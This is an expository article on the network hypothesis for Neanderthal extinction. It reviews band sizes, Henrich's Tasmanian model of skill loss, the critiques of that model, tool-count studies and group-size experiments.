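# Social networks, long-distance exchange and cumulative culture in the success of Homo sapiens

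## What the network hypothesis says about Homo sapiens and Neanderthals

Neanderthals were a human population that lived in Europe and western Asia from about 430,000 to about 40,000 years ago. Homo sapiens, the species of all living people, evolved in Africa and was present in northwestern Europe from around 47,000 years ago, according to *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026). The two populations interbred, and people whose ancestry lies outside Africa still carry roughly 2 percent Neanderthal DNA. Neanderthals had lived through several hundred thousand years of shifting climate, but they disappeared within several thousand years of Homo sapiens arriving.

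Archaeologists have struggled to find a failing that would explain why Neanderthals disappeared. Neanderthals had large brains and hunted large game, and they also ate birds, rabbits, aquatic foods and plants. From about 200,000 years ago they made pitch, a glue for fixing stone flakes to handles, by heating birch bark to 340–400°C without air. In *Neandertal Demise*, Villa and Roebroeks (2014) reviewed eleven explanations and concluded that the archaeological record supported none of them. These included poorer weapons, a narrower diet, simpler language and the larger social networks of Homo sapiens.

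According to the network hypothesis, Homo sapiens outlasted Neanderthals largely because its groups were linked in larger or denser networks. The hypothesis doesn't require a difference in individual intelligence. Its proponents point to cumulative culture, meaning skills and knowledge that build up over generations until no individual could invent them alone, and to the help that people could get from outside their own group. Researchers are still studying the role of these links. In November 2026, a team led by the University of Cantabria concluded that the spread of Homo sapiens had contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance and that connected groups survived environmental change better, according to ABC Color's *Un estudio vincula la expansión del Homo sapiens con la desaparición neandertal* (2026).

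The network hypothesis has serious rivals. Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), in *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, asked 216 researchers to score possible causes of the Neanderthals' disappearance from 0 to 6. Small population size scored highest, with a mean of 4.44. Social advantages of Homo sapiens, the item closest to the network hypothesis, scored 3.19, about the same as climate and a full point above cognitive advantages. Some researchers doubt that any advantage is needed. In the model that Kolodny and Feldman describe in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (2017), Homo sapiens keeps arriving from Africa, both populations fluctuate by chance, and Neanderthals eventually disappear even though neither species has an advantage.

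### A short chronology

Archaeologists divide this part of European prehistory by toolmaking methods. The Middle Paleolithic is the period of Neanderthal stone industries, mainly the Mousterian. The Upper Paleolithic followed, and most of its toolmakers were Homo sapiens.

| Period or culture | Approximate dates (years ago) | Makers |
|---|---|---|
| Middle Paleolithic in Europe | until 40,000 | Neanderthals |
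| Châtelperronian | 45,000 to 41,000 | probably Neanderthals |
| Upper Paleolithic as a whole | 45,000 to 12,000 | mainly Homo sapiens |
| Aurignacian | from 43,000 | Homo sapiens |
| Gravettian | 34,000 to 24,000 | Homo sapiens |

Several of these entries are in dispute. Many archaeologists credit Neanderthals with the Châtelperronian, an industry best known from France that includes ornaments and bone tools. Others suspect that later objects became mixed into the Neanderthal layers, or that Neanderthals were copying their new neighbours. The date of 43,000 for the Aurignacian is early. Villa and Roebroeks cite radiocarbon models that date several sites of its opening phase, the Proto-Aurignacian, to between 41,500 and 39,900 years ago. Neanderthals may have survived in southern Iberia until about 36,000 years ago, according to *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human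 evolution*.

The order of events matters more to the network hypothesis than their exact dates. Late Neanderthals and the makers of the earliest Aurignacian tools lived in Europe at the same time, but the Gravettian began about 6,000 years after most Neanderthals had disappeared.

### Bands and the groups above them

Nobody has observed a Paleolithic society, so archaeologists infer how people were grouped largely from recent foragers. The basic unit is the band, a foraging group of usually 25 to 50 people who live and move together, though *Reconstructing social networks of Late Glacial and Holocene hunter–gatherers* (Romano, Lozano and Fernández-López de Pablo, 2022) gives a range of 20 to 40. Each band contains several households, and several bands make up a regional group, whose members often share a dialect and deal with one another more than with outsiders.

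Forager bands have loose membership. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022) reports that forager families move between camps every 16 days on average, ranging from every 6 days among the Ache of South America to every 63 among the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari. Whole communities also gather and scatter with the seasons. *The Band Model* (Clinnick, 2016) describes how Walbiri family groups of five to twelve people in Australia's Western Desert came together when the rains filled the large waterholes, sometimes in camps of more than 150.

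Foragers live in small groups but keep up kinship, visiting and exchange across many of them. This solves a problem that White sets out in *A Model-Based Analysis of the Minimum Size of Demographically-Viable Hunter-Gatherer Populations* (2017). A group small enough to feed itself from the land around its camp is too small to last for many generations. In a band of 25, a run of male births or a few early deaths can leave the young adults with nobody to marry. A group large enough to absorb such accidents would soon run short of food if it stayed together.

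Estimates of the wider group's minimum size go back to the anthropologist Joseph Birdsell, who noticed in the 1950s that Australian dialect groups tended to number about 500 people, though many had fewer than 200. In 1974 the archaeologist Martin Wobst tried to calculate the figure by simulating a landscape of hexagonal cells, each home to a band of 25 people. Every male who reached 15 looked for a wife, starting with the nearest bands and working outwards. Over 40 runs of 400 years each, the number of people living in the space between the two spouses' homes ranged from 79 to 332. A search that far covers one or two rings of cells around the home cell. Wobst therefore put the size of a mating network, the set of bands among which people find partners, at between 175 people (seven bands, with one ring) and 475 (nineteen bands, with two).

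White later got a lower number from a model in which distance never prevented a marriage. In that model, a steady population of about 150 was largely safe from dying out by chance over 400 years. Real foragers had to find partners across distances, so 150 is best read as a minimum. *Large scale and regional demographic responses to climatic changes in Europe* gives a much higher suggested minimum of about 1,500 people for a viable population, although 100 to 500 may be enough to avoid the effects of inbreeding.

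These calculations apply to any people living in small bands, including Neanderthals. Neanderthals lasted nearly 400,000 years, so they almost certainly had mating networks of some kind for most of that time. A version of the network hypothesis that assumes Neanderthal bands were isolated from each other is therefore a poor starting point. If the two species differed, it was a difference of degree in how far and how reliably their contacts extended beyond the minimum needed for survival.

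### How a network could help

A wider network might have given Homo sapiens several distinct benefits, which writers on the subject often run together.

More people and more contacts should produce more inventions, partly because people can combine ideas from different places. Migliano and Vinicius give the example of kits for processing ochre, a red pigment, from about 100,000 years ago. Their makers drew on techniques that had appeared at separate times, including using pigments, controlling fire and gathering shellfish. Migliano and Vinicius also write that hunter-gatherers have more chances to learn than chimpanzees do. A male chimpanzee may watch around 20 other adult males use tools in his lifetime, compared with over 300 for a hunter-gatherer.

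Inventions also last only if other people learn them. If only a handful of people learn a difficult craft, one early death or one bad apprentice can end it. With more learners, someone is more likely to equal the best living maker. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich used this reasoning in a model to explain the loss of technology in Tasmania, and has since described connected populations as a "collective brain".

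Distant allies are a kind of insurance. When game fails to arrive or drought sets in, a band can stay with people who live far enough away to have escaped the same disaster. The archaeologist Robert Whallon called such ties "safety nets". He thought ornaments and other objects of no practical use, found far from where they came from, were traces of the contacts that maintained these ties. As Romano and colleagues note, a later model by Ben Fitzhugh's team predicted that foragers would build the most connections where food was scarce and unpredictable and contact was easy.

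Lastly, a wide mating network, the subject of Wobst's simulation, spares people from marrying close relatives, evens out chance shortages of men or women, and supplies settlers for a valley whose inhabitants have died out.

Each of these can hold without the others. People may marry into the next band for generations and learn nothing new, because the neighbours make the same tools. One visitor can bring a technique without affecting inbreeding. A friend 200 kilometres away may save a family in a drought but have no skill to teach. The timescales also differ, since a family in a drought needs help within months, while inbreeding does its damage over generations. So a genome with no signs of inbreeding doesn't show whether the person had distant allies, and a bead from far away doesn't prove that the people who wore it kept more skills alive.

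In the late 1990s, the archaeologist Clive Gamble explicitly contrasted the two species using the idea of a "release from proximity", which the anthropologist Lars Rodseth and colleagues had proposed in 1991. The idea is that humans, unlike other primates, can keep up a relationship with someone who is not there. Gamble saw the best early evidence for such relationships in the Aurignacian. He thought that Neanderthals who wore Châtelperronian ornaments were capable of complex behaviour, but practised it inside small, closed networks of people who met face to face. Clinnick disagrees. He compared Middle and Upper Paleolithic sites in France and Germany and concluded that both species probably lived in communities that split up and came together in much the same way.

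### Size, density and connectivity

Much of the literature mixes up quantities that can change independently. Population size is the number of people, and density is the number of people per unit area. Network size is the number of people or bands that one band can reach through its contacts. Connectivity is how many links exist between groups and how often people use them.

Suppose that 1,200 people live in 48 bands of 25, and that the bands form eight clusters of six with no contact between clusters. Each cluster has 150 people, which on White's figures is just about enough to avoid dying out by chance. But an invention in one cluster stays there, and a cluster that loses its food supply has nobody to ask for help. If a few families move between neighbouring clusters each year, ideas and marriage partners can reach all 48 bands, even though the population and its density stay the same.

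A stone that someone carried a long way may be a sign of a large network or only of a sparse population, because people in thinly settled country have to travel further to find a partner. The archaeologist Lewis Binford proposed that mobile foragers who live on land animals do not exceed about 3.4 people per 100 square kilometres. At that density, Wobst's larger mating network of 475 people would occupy about 14,000 square kilometres, a square nearly 120 kilometres on each side. At a tenth of that density, each side would be over 370 kilometres.

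The distinction between population size and connectivity also separates the network hypothesis from its most popular rival, which explains the Neanderthals' extinction by their small numbers. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, modelled three dangers for small populations: inbreeding, random swings in births and deaths, and Allee effects, in which growth slows because mates are hard to find. They found that small numbers alone might have caused the extinction, even if the Neanderthals' cognitive, social and cultural traits had been identical to those of Homo sapiens. Size and connectivity are hard to separate in practice, because a large population that has broken into isolated groups faces the dangers of a small one. The survey of 216 researchers had no separate item for connectivity, so some of those who chose population size may have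 had both in mind.

### Two tests for the evidence

For every case that people cite for the network hypothesis, we need to ask whether the evidence shows a network and whether it shows that Neanderthals lacked one before they disappeared.

It can be hard to tell from objects even whether a network existed. A flint that turns up 100 kilometres from its source may have passed through several hands, or one hunter may have carried it the whole way. Villa and Roebroeks consider it almost impossible to tell the two cases apart.

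Other finds are convincing evidence of long-distance networks but don't help compare Homo sapiens with Neanderthals. *Far-reaching hunter-gatherer networks during the Last Glacial Maximum in Western Europe* describes stone tools from a site in central Spain, made by the Solutrean culture during the coldest part of the last ice age. The stone came from southwestern France, 600 to 700 kilometres away, and the connection lasted for about 1,400 years. But by then Neanderthals had been gone for more than ten thousand years. Homo sapiens may not have built such networks until long after Neanderthals disappeared.

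To avoid this trap, Villa and Roebroeks compared Neanderthals only with Homo sapiens who lived between 200,000 and 40,000 years ago. They found no significant difference in how far stone had travelled. This is a difficulty for the hypothesis, but their Homo sapiens lived in Africa and southwestern Asia, so the comparison leaves out the people who entered Europe and made the first Aurignacian tools.

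Neanderthal populations differed from one another. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues studied 27 late Neanderthals from Belgium and France and found no sign of the mating between close relatives that geneticists had seen in Neanderthals from the Altai mountains of Siberia. They infer that the western groups were larger or better connected. Yet *Long genetic and social isolation in Neanderthals before their extinction* describes a lineage that had little contact with others. Evidence of isolation at one site is therefore weak support for a claim about the whole species.

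## Tasmania and the models of population size and lost skills

The best-known argument that isolation can make people lose skills comes from Tasmania, an island 200 kilometres south of mainland Australia. People walked there about 34,000 years ago over a land bridge exposed by lower seas. Rising seas flooded the bridge between about 13,500 and 10,000 years ago, and over the following millennia they covered about two-fifths of the new island. The Tasmanians then lived without outside contact until European ships arrived. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argued that this isolation left each Tasmanian with fewer people to learn from, and that the hardest skills decayed as a result. Much later writing on networks and cumulative culture is based on the model in that paper.

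### What disappeared

Most of the evidence comes from the archaeologist Rhys Jones, who excavated heaps of discarded shell in northwestern Tasmania in the 1960s. In layers about 7,000 years old at Rocky Cape, Jones found one bone tool for every three stone tools. Three thousand years later the ratio was one to fifteen, and by about 3,500 years ago there were no bone tools. Fish probably supplied about a fifth of the Tasmanians' meat between 8,000 and 5,000 years ago, but fish bones disappear from sites all over the island by 3,800 years ago. The Tasmanians refused fish with disgust when Europeans offered it to them.

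Henrich listed more things that the Tasmanians either lost or never developed, including fishhooks, nets, boomerangs, spear-throwers and tools with handles. Tasmanians slung wallaby skins over their shoulders, while people across the strait wore fitted cloaks of possum skin. By Henrich's count, the Tasmanian toolkit had about 24 items, and mainland Australians had nearly all of these plus hundreds more. Tasmanian stone tools, by contrast, became smaller and finer, and their makers used stone from more distant sources. Henrich assumed that Tasmanians had the same mental abilities as everyone else, whereas Jones had written of a "slow strangulation of the mind". Henrich therefore looked for a cause that would damage some skills and spare others.

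Critics accept very little of this list. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) argue in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. These were simple to make, since the maker only had to break a long bone and rub the end on something rough. At the time of European contact, Tasmanians were still making woven baskets, bark canoes and shell necklaces, all of which are harder to make. A population large enough to keep building canoes should also have been able to keep making bone points.

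The loss of fishing is also in doubt. The archaeologist Everett Bassett suggested that the fish bones at Rocky Cape came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered. Henrich replied that seal bones continue through the later layers but fish bones do not. *The empirical case against the 'demographic turn' in Palaeolithic archaeology* (Collard, Vaesen and colleagues, 2016) also cites historical records suggesting that some Tasmanians did eat fish when Europeans arrived.

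Collard and colleagues traced the figure of "hundreds" of extra mainland tools to a rough guess by Jones, who had added together the tools of several mainland tribes. They preferred systematic counts of food-getting tools, which exist for five Aboriginal populations. The Tasmanians had 11 such tools, the same as the Tiwi, who live on two islands off Australia's north coast. The people of Groote Eylandt had 13, the Pitapita 15 and the Arrernte 16. Collard and colleagues conclude that the Tasmanians were at the low end of the range but were not outliers.

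Counting the parts of each tool gives a wider gap. The Tasmanian tools had 15 parts in all and the Tiwi tools 14, compared with 32 for Groote Eylandt, 42 for the Arrernte and 63 for the Pitapita. Henrich had already cited the Tiwi in support of his argument, because they too had little contact with the mainland and apparently believed it was the land of the dead. But Groote Eylandt is also an island, and five populations are too few to settle whether he is right.

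### Lost skills or abandoned ones

People sometimes give up a technology because it is no longer worth the effort. Several archaeologists think this happened in Tasmania. One proposed that grease and ochre on bare skin kept out the cold better than clothing. Another thought that fishing was a poor use of time for people who could hunt seals and seabirds.

Andersson and Read (2016), in *The Evolution of Cultural Complexity*, develop this objection. The Tasmanian diet had more than enough protein and too little carbohydrate. Shellfish supply some carbohydrate, but the fish found at some early sites was a lean species that would have supplied no carbohydrate and little fat. Andersson and Read also connect bone points with sewing and note that the points come almost entirely from very cold periods, so a warmer climate may have removed the need for them. The dates don't fit this explanation well,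 since one bone point from Oatlands is about 6,000 years old and the Rocky Cape series continues for more than two thousand years after that.

Henrich answered by looking at other foragers in cold, wet places. Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lies ten degrees further south than Tasmania. Its inhabitants also lived on seals, birds and shellfish, but they caught fish with lines, spears and nets, made many tools from bone, and sewed capes and moccasins. They also used grease against the cold, often on their robes. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with larger populations to the north.

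This comparison is good evidence against the view that a cold coast makes fishing and clothing pointless, but it is less useful for explaining why one particular item disappeared. Healthy populations sometimes ignore good food. Collard and colleagues give the example of Britain's first farmers, who ate nothing from the sea even when they lived beside it and their numbers were growing fast. The safest reading of the Tasmanian evidence is that people stopped making bone tools and probably fished much less, but nobody has shown that they forgot how to do either.

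### Henrich's model, step by step

Suppose N people practise a skill, such as making nets. Each person has a skill level, z, and the population average is z̄. The model gives the change in z̄ from one generation to the next.

First, every learner finds the most skilled person in the population and tries to copy them. Henrich assumed that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. If its most common value is a and its spread is β, the long tail pulls the average up to a + 0.577β, where 0.577 is a constant named after Euler. The expected skill of the best person among N is a + β(0.577 + ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm. The best person is therefore expected to be β ln N above the average, which is what learners stand to gain by copying that person rather than an average one.

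Second, copies are usually worse than the original. The most common result falls short of the expert's level by α. Results vary around that point with a fixed spread, β, because learners misunderstand different things, try different experiments and have different luck. A few learners end up better than the expert. On average, a copy falls short by α − 0.577β.

Adding the gain from choosing well to the loss from copying badly gives the mean change in skill per generation:

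Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill rises when this is positive and decays when it is negative. Setting it to zero gives the critical population, N* = exp(α/β − 0.577). The ratio α/β measures how hard the skill is to pass on, and is high when learners nearly always fall short of the person they copy and seldom do better by luck.

For a skill with an α/β of 7, the critical population is exp(6.423), or about 616 learners. Each learner has roughly a 1 in 1,100 chance of surpassing the expert. With 616 learners, at least one does so in about 43 percent of generations, and the gains in those generations offset the losses in the others. If α/β is 8, the critical population is about 1,670.

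If the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, the change per generation in the easier skill drops from +1.9 to +0.5 (in units of β), so people keep improving, but more slowly. For the harder skill, it goes from +0.9 to −0.5, and the skill starts to decay. Henrich could therefore explain why stone tools improved while bone tools disappeared on the same island. His own estimate for Tasmania started with 4,000 inhabitants. He reduced this to 1,000 learners by leaving out children and assuming that men and women learned different crafts, or to 800 by also leaving out the elderly.

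The model also explains why a useful skill might stay lost. Somebody may well reinvent a barbed spear, but their pupils will make slightly worse ones, and their pupils' pupils worse still. In a population below the critical size, the invention fades again, perhaps too quickly to leave any archaeological trace. Henrich thought this was an advantage over explanations based on chance alone, under which useful skills should reappear at some point in several thousand years.

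### Why extra people bring smaller and smaller gains

Population enters the formula as a logarithm, so its effect depends on the proportion by which it grows. Doubling the number of learners adds 0.69β to the change in skill, whether they go from 100 to 200 or from 10,000 to 20,000. Most newcomers are of ordinary ability and make no difference, because learners copy only the best person, and the chance of finding someone better falls exponentially towards the top of the scale. A population has to become 2.72 times as large to raise the expected best skill by β. The critical population rises by the same factor each time α/β goes up by one, which is why it went from 616 to 1,670 in the example.

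This makes connections between small groups very valuable. If the 1,200 people in the eight isolated clusters began to share everything they know, the pool of learners would become eight times as large and the change in skill would rise by 2.1β, without any population growth. The same eightfold increase would add just as much in a population of a million.

The logarithmic relationship depends on Henrich's assumptions. In the model of *Greater than the sum of its parts*, separate populations combine their inventions when migrants move between them, and the number of cultural traits grows as a power of population size, so small increases in population have disproportionately large effects. *Cultural evolution by capital accumulation* finds a ceiling, because people in a large population have to spend more of their time learning what others have already invented. According to *Opening strategies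 in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, data from several fields roughly follow a logarithm, though music and language don't clearly evolve faster in larger populations.

N is the number of people who learn from one another, which may be very different from the number in a census. Henrich (2006), in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, gave reasons to treat all of Tasmania as one pool of learners. Hunting with dogs spread quickly across the island after Europeans introduced them, and a fine stone from a quarry near the west coast has been found at sites 80 kilometres away and more widely along the western and northern coasts. This is evidence only of contact within the island, but Henrich acknowledged that his explanation also requires links between Tasmania and the mainland before the flood. Without those links, the rising sea would not have reduced the number of people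 Tasmanians could learn from.

### Adding migration between groups

Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas extended the model in *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior* (2009) to explain why art, ornaments and complex weapons appeared at different times in different parts of the world. Their simulation replaced the single pool of learners with many subpopulations.

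In the simulation in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (Vaesen 2012), each child first learns from one parent, with the same kind of copying error as in Henrich's model. The child may then choose a second teacher from the adults who are now more skilled than the child, and is more likely to choose a better adult. The child keeps the new version only if it is an improvement. The children then replace the adults, and some people move to other subpopulations. Increasing migration between subpopulations had the same effect on skill as increasing the size of an isolated population.

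This is the closest the early models come to the network hypothesis. It also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a rise in skill could come from more people, more movement or both.

Powell and his co-authors then compared their results with prehistory. They used the DNA of living people to estimate past population densities, and took the density of Europe at the start of the Upper Paleolithic as the level needed for the new behaviour. If they were right, other regions should have acquired it when they reached the same density. Collard and colleagues report that the dates matched in sub-Saharan Africa, North Africa and the Levant, but not in southern, central or northern Asia. The behaviour also disappeared from sub-Saharan Africa between about 75,000 and 40,000 years ago, although density there had not fallen below the supposed threshold.

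Later estimates from whole genomes made the fit worse. They indicated that the African population was declining when the new behaviour first appeared there, and that the European population was at a historic low when it reached Europe. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a reply by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues published in November 2016, argued that all such estimates confound the size of a population with the way it is divided. A population split into groups that seldom mix keeps more genetic diversity, so it looks larger in genetic estimates, but in the models of skill the same split makes it act as if it were smaller. A genetic estimate could therefore suggest growth when the population size relevant to skill had fallen. This argument weakens the critics' evidence, but it also weakens the original match, which relied on estimates of the same kind.

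### Whom do people copy?

Vaesen and colleagues disputed a central assumption of both models, that learners seek out skilled teachers. They cited studies of small-scale societies in which people learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where children learned only from a parent, or where everybody copied the most common behaviour, increasing the population did not increase skill. When people copied at random, it did so only within a certain range of population sizes.

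Henrich had defended his assumption as cautious, because if skills decay even when everyone can find the best teacher on the island, they should decay faster when people have to learn from someone worse. Vaesen had agreed in 2012, and had also found that Henrich's result survived, slightly weakened, when skill followed a normal distribution instead of a Gumbel distribution. But he noticed that in a model meant to explain a gain in skill, like that of Powell and his co-authors, the same assumption exaggerates how much a growing population gains. When Vaesen made the learners in their simulation choose the second teacher at random or follow the majority, the effect of population disappeared.

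Proponents of the network hypothesis mostly want to explain why Homo sapiens gained more skills than Neanderthals, but the Tasmanian model is better supported as an explanation of how skills are lost.

Henrich and colleagues replied that people learn in two stages. Children first learn from their parents, then from someone else if that person is clearly better. Henrich's 2004 paper already included a version of this. If a proportion p of learning comes from the expert and the rest from parents, the change in skill is p times the value given by the original formula. Skills rise or decay more slowly, but the critical population size stays the same as long as p is above zero.

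They also reread the studies that the critics had cited. Aka foragers in central Africa told researchers that they had learned most of their skills from their parents, but the same study reports that young men learned from great elephant hunters and prestigious healers. Among the Penan of Borneo, the hunters who were best at imitating macaque calls had learned the technique from a neighbouring people. In the Congo Basin, the anthropologist Robert Aunger compared adults' food taboos with those of their parents and found that people had changed their taboos after the age of 20, regardless of where they might say they had learned them. The reply is convincing on this point, because the models need only some later learning from experts, even though learning from parents may come first and take up most of childhood.

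The two sides also disagreed about what happens after skill declines. Vaesen and colleagues imagined people whose nets catch 90 fish a day instead of 100. These people might carry on as before, practise more, or trade for food, but they would have no obvious reason to give up nets. Henrich and colleagues thought that many technologies fail more abruptly. Someone who forgets how to make a bowstring has no bow at all, rather than one that is 10 percent worse, and soon nobody has any reason to learn about arrows. Both descriptions are plausible, but for different objects. A bone point rubbed to shape on a rough stone seems more like the net, unless it was part of a more demanding craft such as tailoring.

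### A model with several causes

Andersson and Read found that Henrich's conclusion goes beyond his calculation. His formula describes how well people perform one skill. His claim that a smaller population ends up with simpler technology is a separate, informal step. It assumes that people already have skills close to the limit of what their numbers can support, so that any fall in population leaves some skills above the limit. If all their skills were well below the limit, the population could fall a long way with no effect. The formula also keeps α fixed. In practice, a net-maker who struggles may settle for a simpler net, which is easier to teach, and the decline would stop there.

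Andersson and Read reject the strong claim that population size is the main cause of complex culture, but accept that it may be one cause among several. They also draw on the older idea that crowding forces people to get more food from the same land and so rewards better tools. Another cause is the risk of hunger. People who depend on catching a seal through the ice on a particular day have good reason to build an elaborate harpoon. They also include differences in how accurately people copy and how actively they teach.

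Their best example comes from the Angmaksalik, an Inuit group of about 400 in eastern Greenland, who made a harpoon with 36 parts. All the Inuit of Greenland together numbered about 6,000, spread over thousands of kilometres of coast. If numbers were decisive, a population this small should have struggled to keep such a tool. The example shows that very few people can maintain a complex tool when they badly need it, but it does not refute Henrich's formula, because nobody has measured α and β for harpoons.

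Other theorists also emphasized social learning but focused on the links between people rather than the number of people. *Opening strategies in the game of go* cites work by Ryan Baldini, among others, as showing that population size matters less than how a population is structured. A learner in a population of 4,000 gets little benefit from an expert they never meet. Henrich and colleagues report a similar finding by Kobayashi and Aoki, who treated the total population and the number of people each learner could observe as separate variables and found that both had important effects. This shift in focus helps the network hypothesis because it makes connectivity a cause in its own right.

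### Counting tools in real societies

If the models are right, larger populations should have more tools and more complicated ones. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested this on 10 fishing and farming societies in Oceania, where the sea makes it fairly clear which societies are isolated. Larger populations had more kinds of tools for catching marine animals, and their tools had more parts on average. This held after Kline and Boyd allowed for the risk of food shortage and for how thoroughly anthropologists had studied each society.

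Collard and colleagues counted eight studies that compared population size with at least one other explanation. Population size mattered in two of them and made no difference in the other six.

| Sample | What the researchers measured | Did population size matter? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 fishing and farming societies in Oceania | Tools for catching marine animals | Yes |
| 40 farming and herding societies | Food-getting tools | Yes |
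| 20 forager societies worldwide | Food-getting tools | No, risk of food shortage did |
| The same 20 societies, with more measures | Food-getting tools | No, risk and mobility did |
| 85 forager societies in western North America | All objects and techniques | No, environmental risk did |
| 49 forager societies on several continents | Food-getting tools | No, risk did |
| Texas, 13,000 to 400 years ago | Types of stone point | No, global temperature did |
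| Central California, about 950 to 700 years ago | Change from nets to hooks and lines | No, changing returns fitted better |

Both positive results come from food-producing societies, while all six negative results come from foragers, and everyone in the Paleolithic was a forager. The second positive result, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), is striking because the same team has mostly found the opposite among foragers. Larger farming societies tend to have specialists, such as smiths and carpenters, who can each master one difficult craft. Neither positive study allowed for this.

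A weak point in the Oceanian result is Hawaii, by far the most unusual case in the sample, which Andersson and Read note relied heavily on fish farming. Kline and Boyd also tested the effect of each society's contact with others and found one just short of statistical significance. That effect disappears when Hawaii is excluded.

Henrich and colleagues had two main objections to the negative studies. They argued first that the studies are not independent, since several use the same or overlapping data, and that the Californian study contains no real test. They also argued that the researchers had measured the populations of the wrong groups. The forager samples treat nine Shoshone groups and four Paiute groups as separate cultures, although Shoshone groups intermarried, fought as allies and held rituals together. Some peoples of northern California also shared a shell currency.

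The population figures are unreliable. Henrich and colleagues compared the figures used in most of these studies with a careful census review that covered 15 of the same Californian groups, and the two sources agreed for only one group. For the North Foothill Yokuts, one source gives 360 people and the other 3,900. Errors of this size could hide a real effect of population size. Collard and colleagues replied that most of the figures for farmers had been obtained in the same way, and those figures did show an effect. Henrich and colleagues disagreed, because the farming populations were larger and often had their own languages and territories.

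The objection that the forager studies counted the wrong people is fair. It also means that those studies cannot support the models, and that any future failure of the models could be blamed on unrecorded contacts. A proper test would need a separate measure of who learned from whom. The two sets of results may still be compatible. If dozens of neighbouring groups in western North America could all learn from one another, they had access to much the same inventions, and the risk of hunger could then determine which ones each group used.

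### Group size in the laboratory

Experiments avoid the problem of hidden contacts, because the researcher controls who can learn from whom. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues put volunteers into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and showed them how to draw two objects on a computer. An arrowhead was easy to draw and earned a small, reliable score. A fishing net was difficult and earned more, but mistakes reduced the score. In each round the volunteers could look at what their group had produced in the previous one. Larger groups were more likely to keep the ability to draw the net, and to keep both objects. Small groups tended to lose the net and fall back on the arrowhead.

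In another experiment, published in 2014, Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues compared chains of learners with one person per generation to chains with five. After several generations, the groups of five performed better. Marius Kempe and Alex Mesoudi found the same in an experiment comparing groups of three with single learners.

Andersson and Read doubt that these experiments show Henrich's process at work. In the experiment by Derex and colleagues, scores fell when group size rose from 8 to 16. A bigger group is also more likely to contain at least one person who can still draw a net, even if nobody learns from anyone else. Derex and colleagues accepted that this might be the mechanism, but said it would still be a way for group size to affect culture.

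Experiments with paper aeroplanes have given the opposite result. An early one, with groups of one to three people, found no link between group size and how far the planes flew. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, learners could see the planes of one, two or four people from the previous generation. Flight distance improved only for those who saw one. Those who saw more had better designs available but did not use them, possibly because they could not keep so many in mind. The learners who saw one plane did no better than people working alone, so most of the improvement probably came from trial and error.

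The difference between these tasks fits the idea that other people help most when a skill is too hard to work out alone. The experiments are less relevant to population size than they first appear, because in all of them the researchers varied the number of people whose work a learner could see. That number is closer to the size of a personal network than to the population of an island. It also leaves open how those contacts should be arranged, which other experiments have examined directly.

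In 2015 Adrian Bell applied the model outside the laboratory, to women in Tonga who were learning a difficult weaving technique. Their skill levels followed a Gumbel distribution, as Henrich had assumed, and Bell's estimates of α and β suggested that the technique could easily decay if the teachers were not good enough. The Tongans had already lost it once, after European contact, and weavers had begun to reconstruct it from a tattered piece in a museum.

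### What survives for the comparison with Neanderthals

The mathematics has held up well. In the models, if some people learn from experts and a skill is hard to copy, a small isolated population can lose the skill, and contact with outsiders can prevent the loss. The Tasmanian evidence is much weaker than its fame suggests, and among recent foragers population size is a poor guide to how complex a group's toolkit is. The claim worth keeping is therefore only that the number of people in contact with one another, rather than the total population, can affect whether a skill survives.

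Henrich suggested in 2004 that differences in group size and sociality might explain why Neanderthals and Homo sapiens had different technologies, but his model cannot show that they do. The Tasmanians were Homo sapiens, so their history is evidence of what isolation can do to any humans. To apply the formula to Europe 45,000 years ago, we would need α and β for particular tools and the number of people in each species who learned from one another. Estimates of the Aurignacian population don't supply that last number, because they give only the total number of people.

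Neanderthal technology does offer one rough check. Vaesen and colleagues argued that a population able to go on building canoes could also have kept bone points. By the same reasoning, if Neanderthals passed down how to make birch pitch over many generations, their networks were large enough to sustain at least that skill. They may instead have invented it repeatedly and lost it each time, as Henrich's model predicts for a population below the critical size. We can't determine which happened from pitch found at a few scattered sites.

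## Agta, BaYaka and laboratory groups: how the pattern of contacts affects invention

Henrich's formula depends on the number of people each learner can learn from. Anthropologists have tried to measure this number by asking living foragers whom they had met and by having them wear radio sensors. The results also show who meets whom, and simulations and experiments suggest that this pattern affects invention too. In some of these simulations and experiments, groups did worse when everyone could learn from everyone else.

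### How often people from different bands meet

For *Hunter-Gatherer Inter-Band Interaction Rates* (2014), Hill, Wood and colleagues collected interviews about 1,201 pairs of adults of the same sex from two foraging peoples. The Northern Ache of eastern Paraguay numbered about 560 before their first peaceful contact with outsiders in the early 1970s. They lived in about 20 bands, usually 10 to 30 kilometres apart. In 2009 and 2010, Kim Hill interviewed 32 people who remembered that time. He picked other adults at random from a list and asked whether the interviewee had ever talked with them, shared meat with them or watched them make a tool. The Eastern Hadza of Tanzania numbered about 950, in 49 bands. Brian Wood showed 75 of them photographs and asked similar questions, but only about the previous seven years.

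In 90 percent of the Ache pairs, one person had watched the other make a tool over an average of 11 years, compared with 38 percent of the Hadza pairs over seven years. Hill and colleagues converted these answers into a yearly chance of 28 percent for the Ache and 9 percent for the Hadza. Ache bands roamed across the whole territory and met every year for ritual club fights, while Hadza bands tended to stay in their own areas. The Ache were recalling events from about 40 years earlier, although earlier checks had found that they accurately remembered who had lived with whom.

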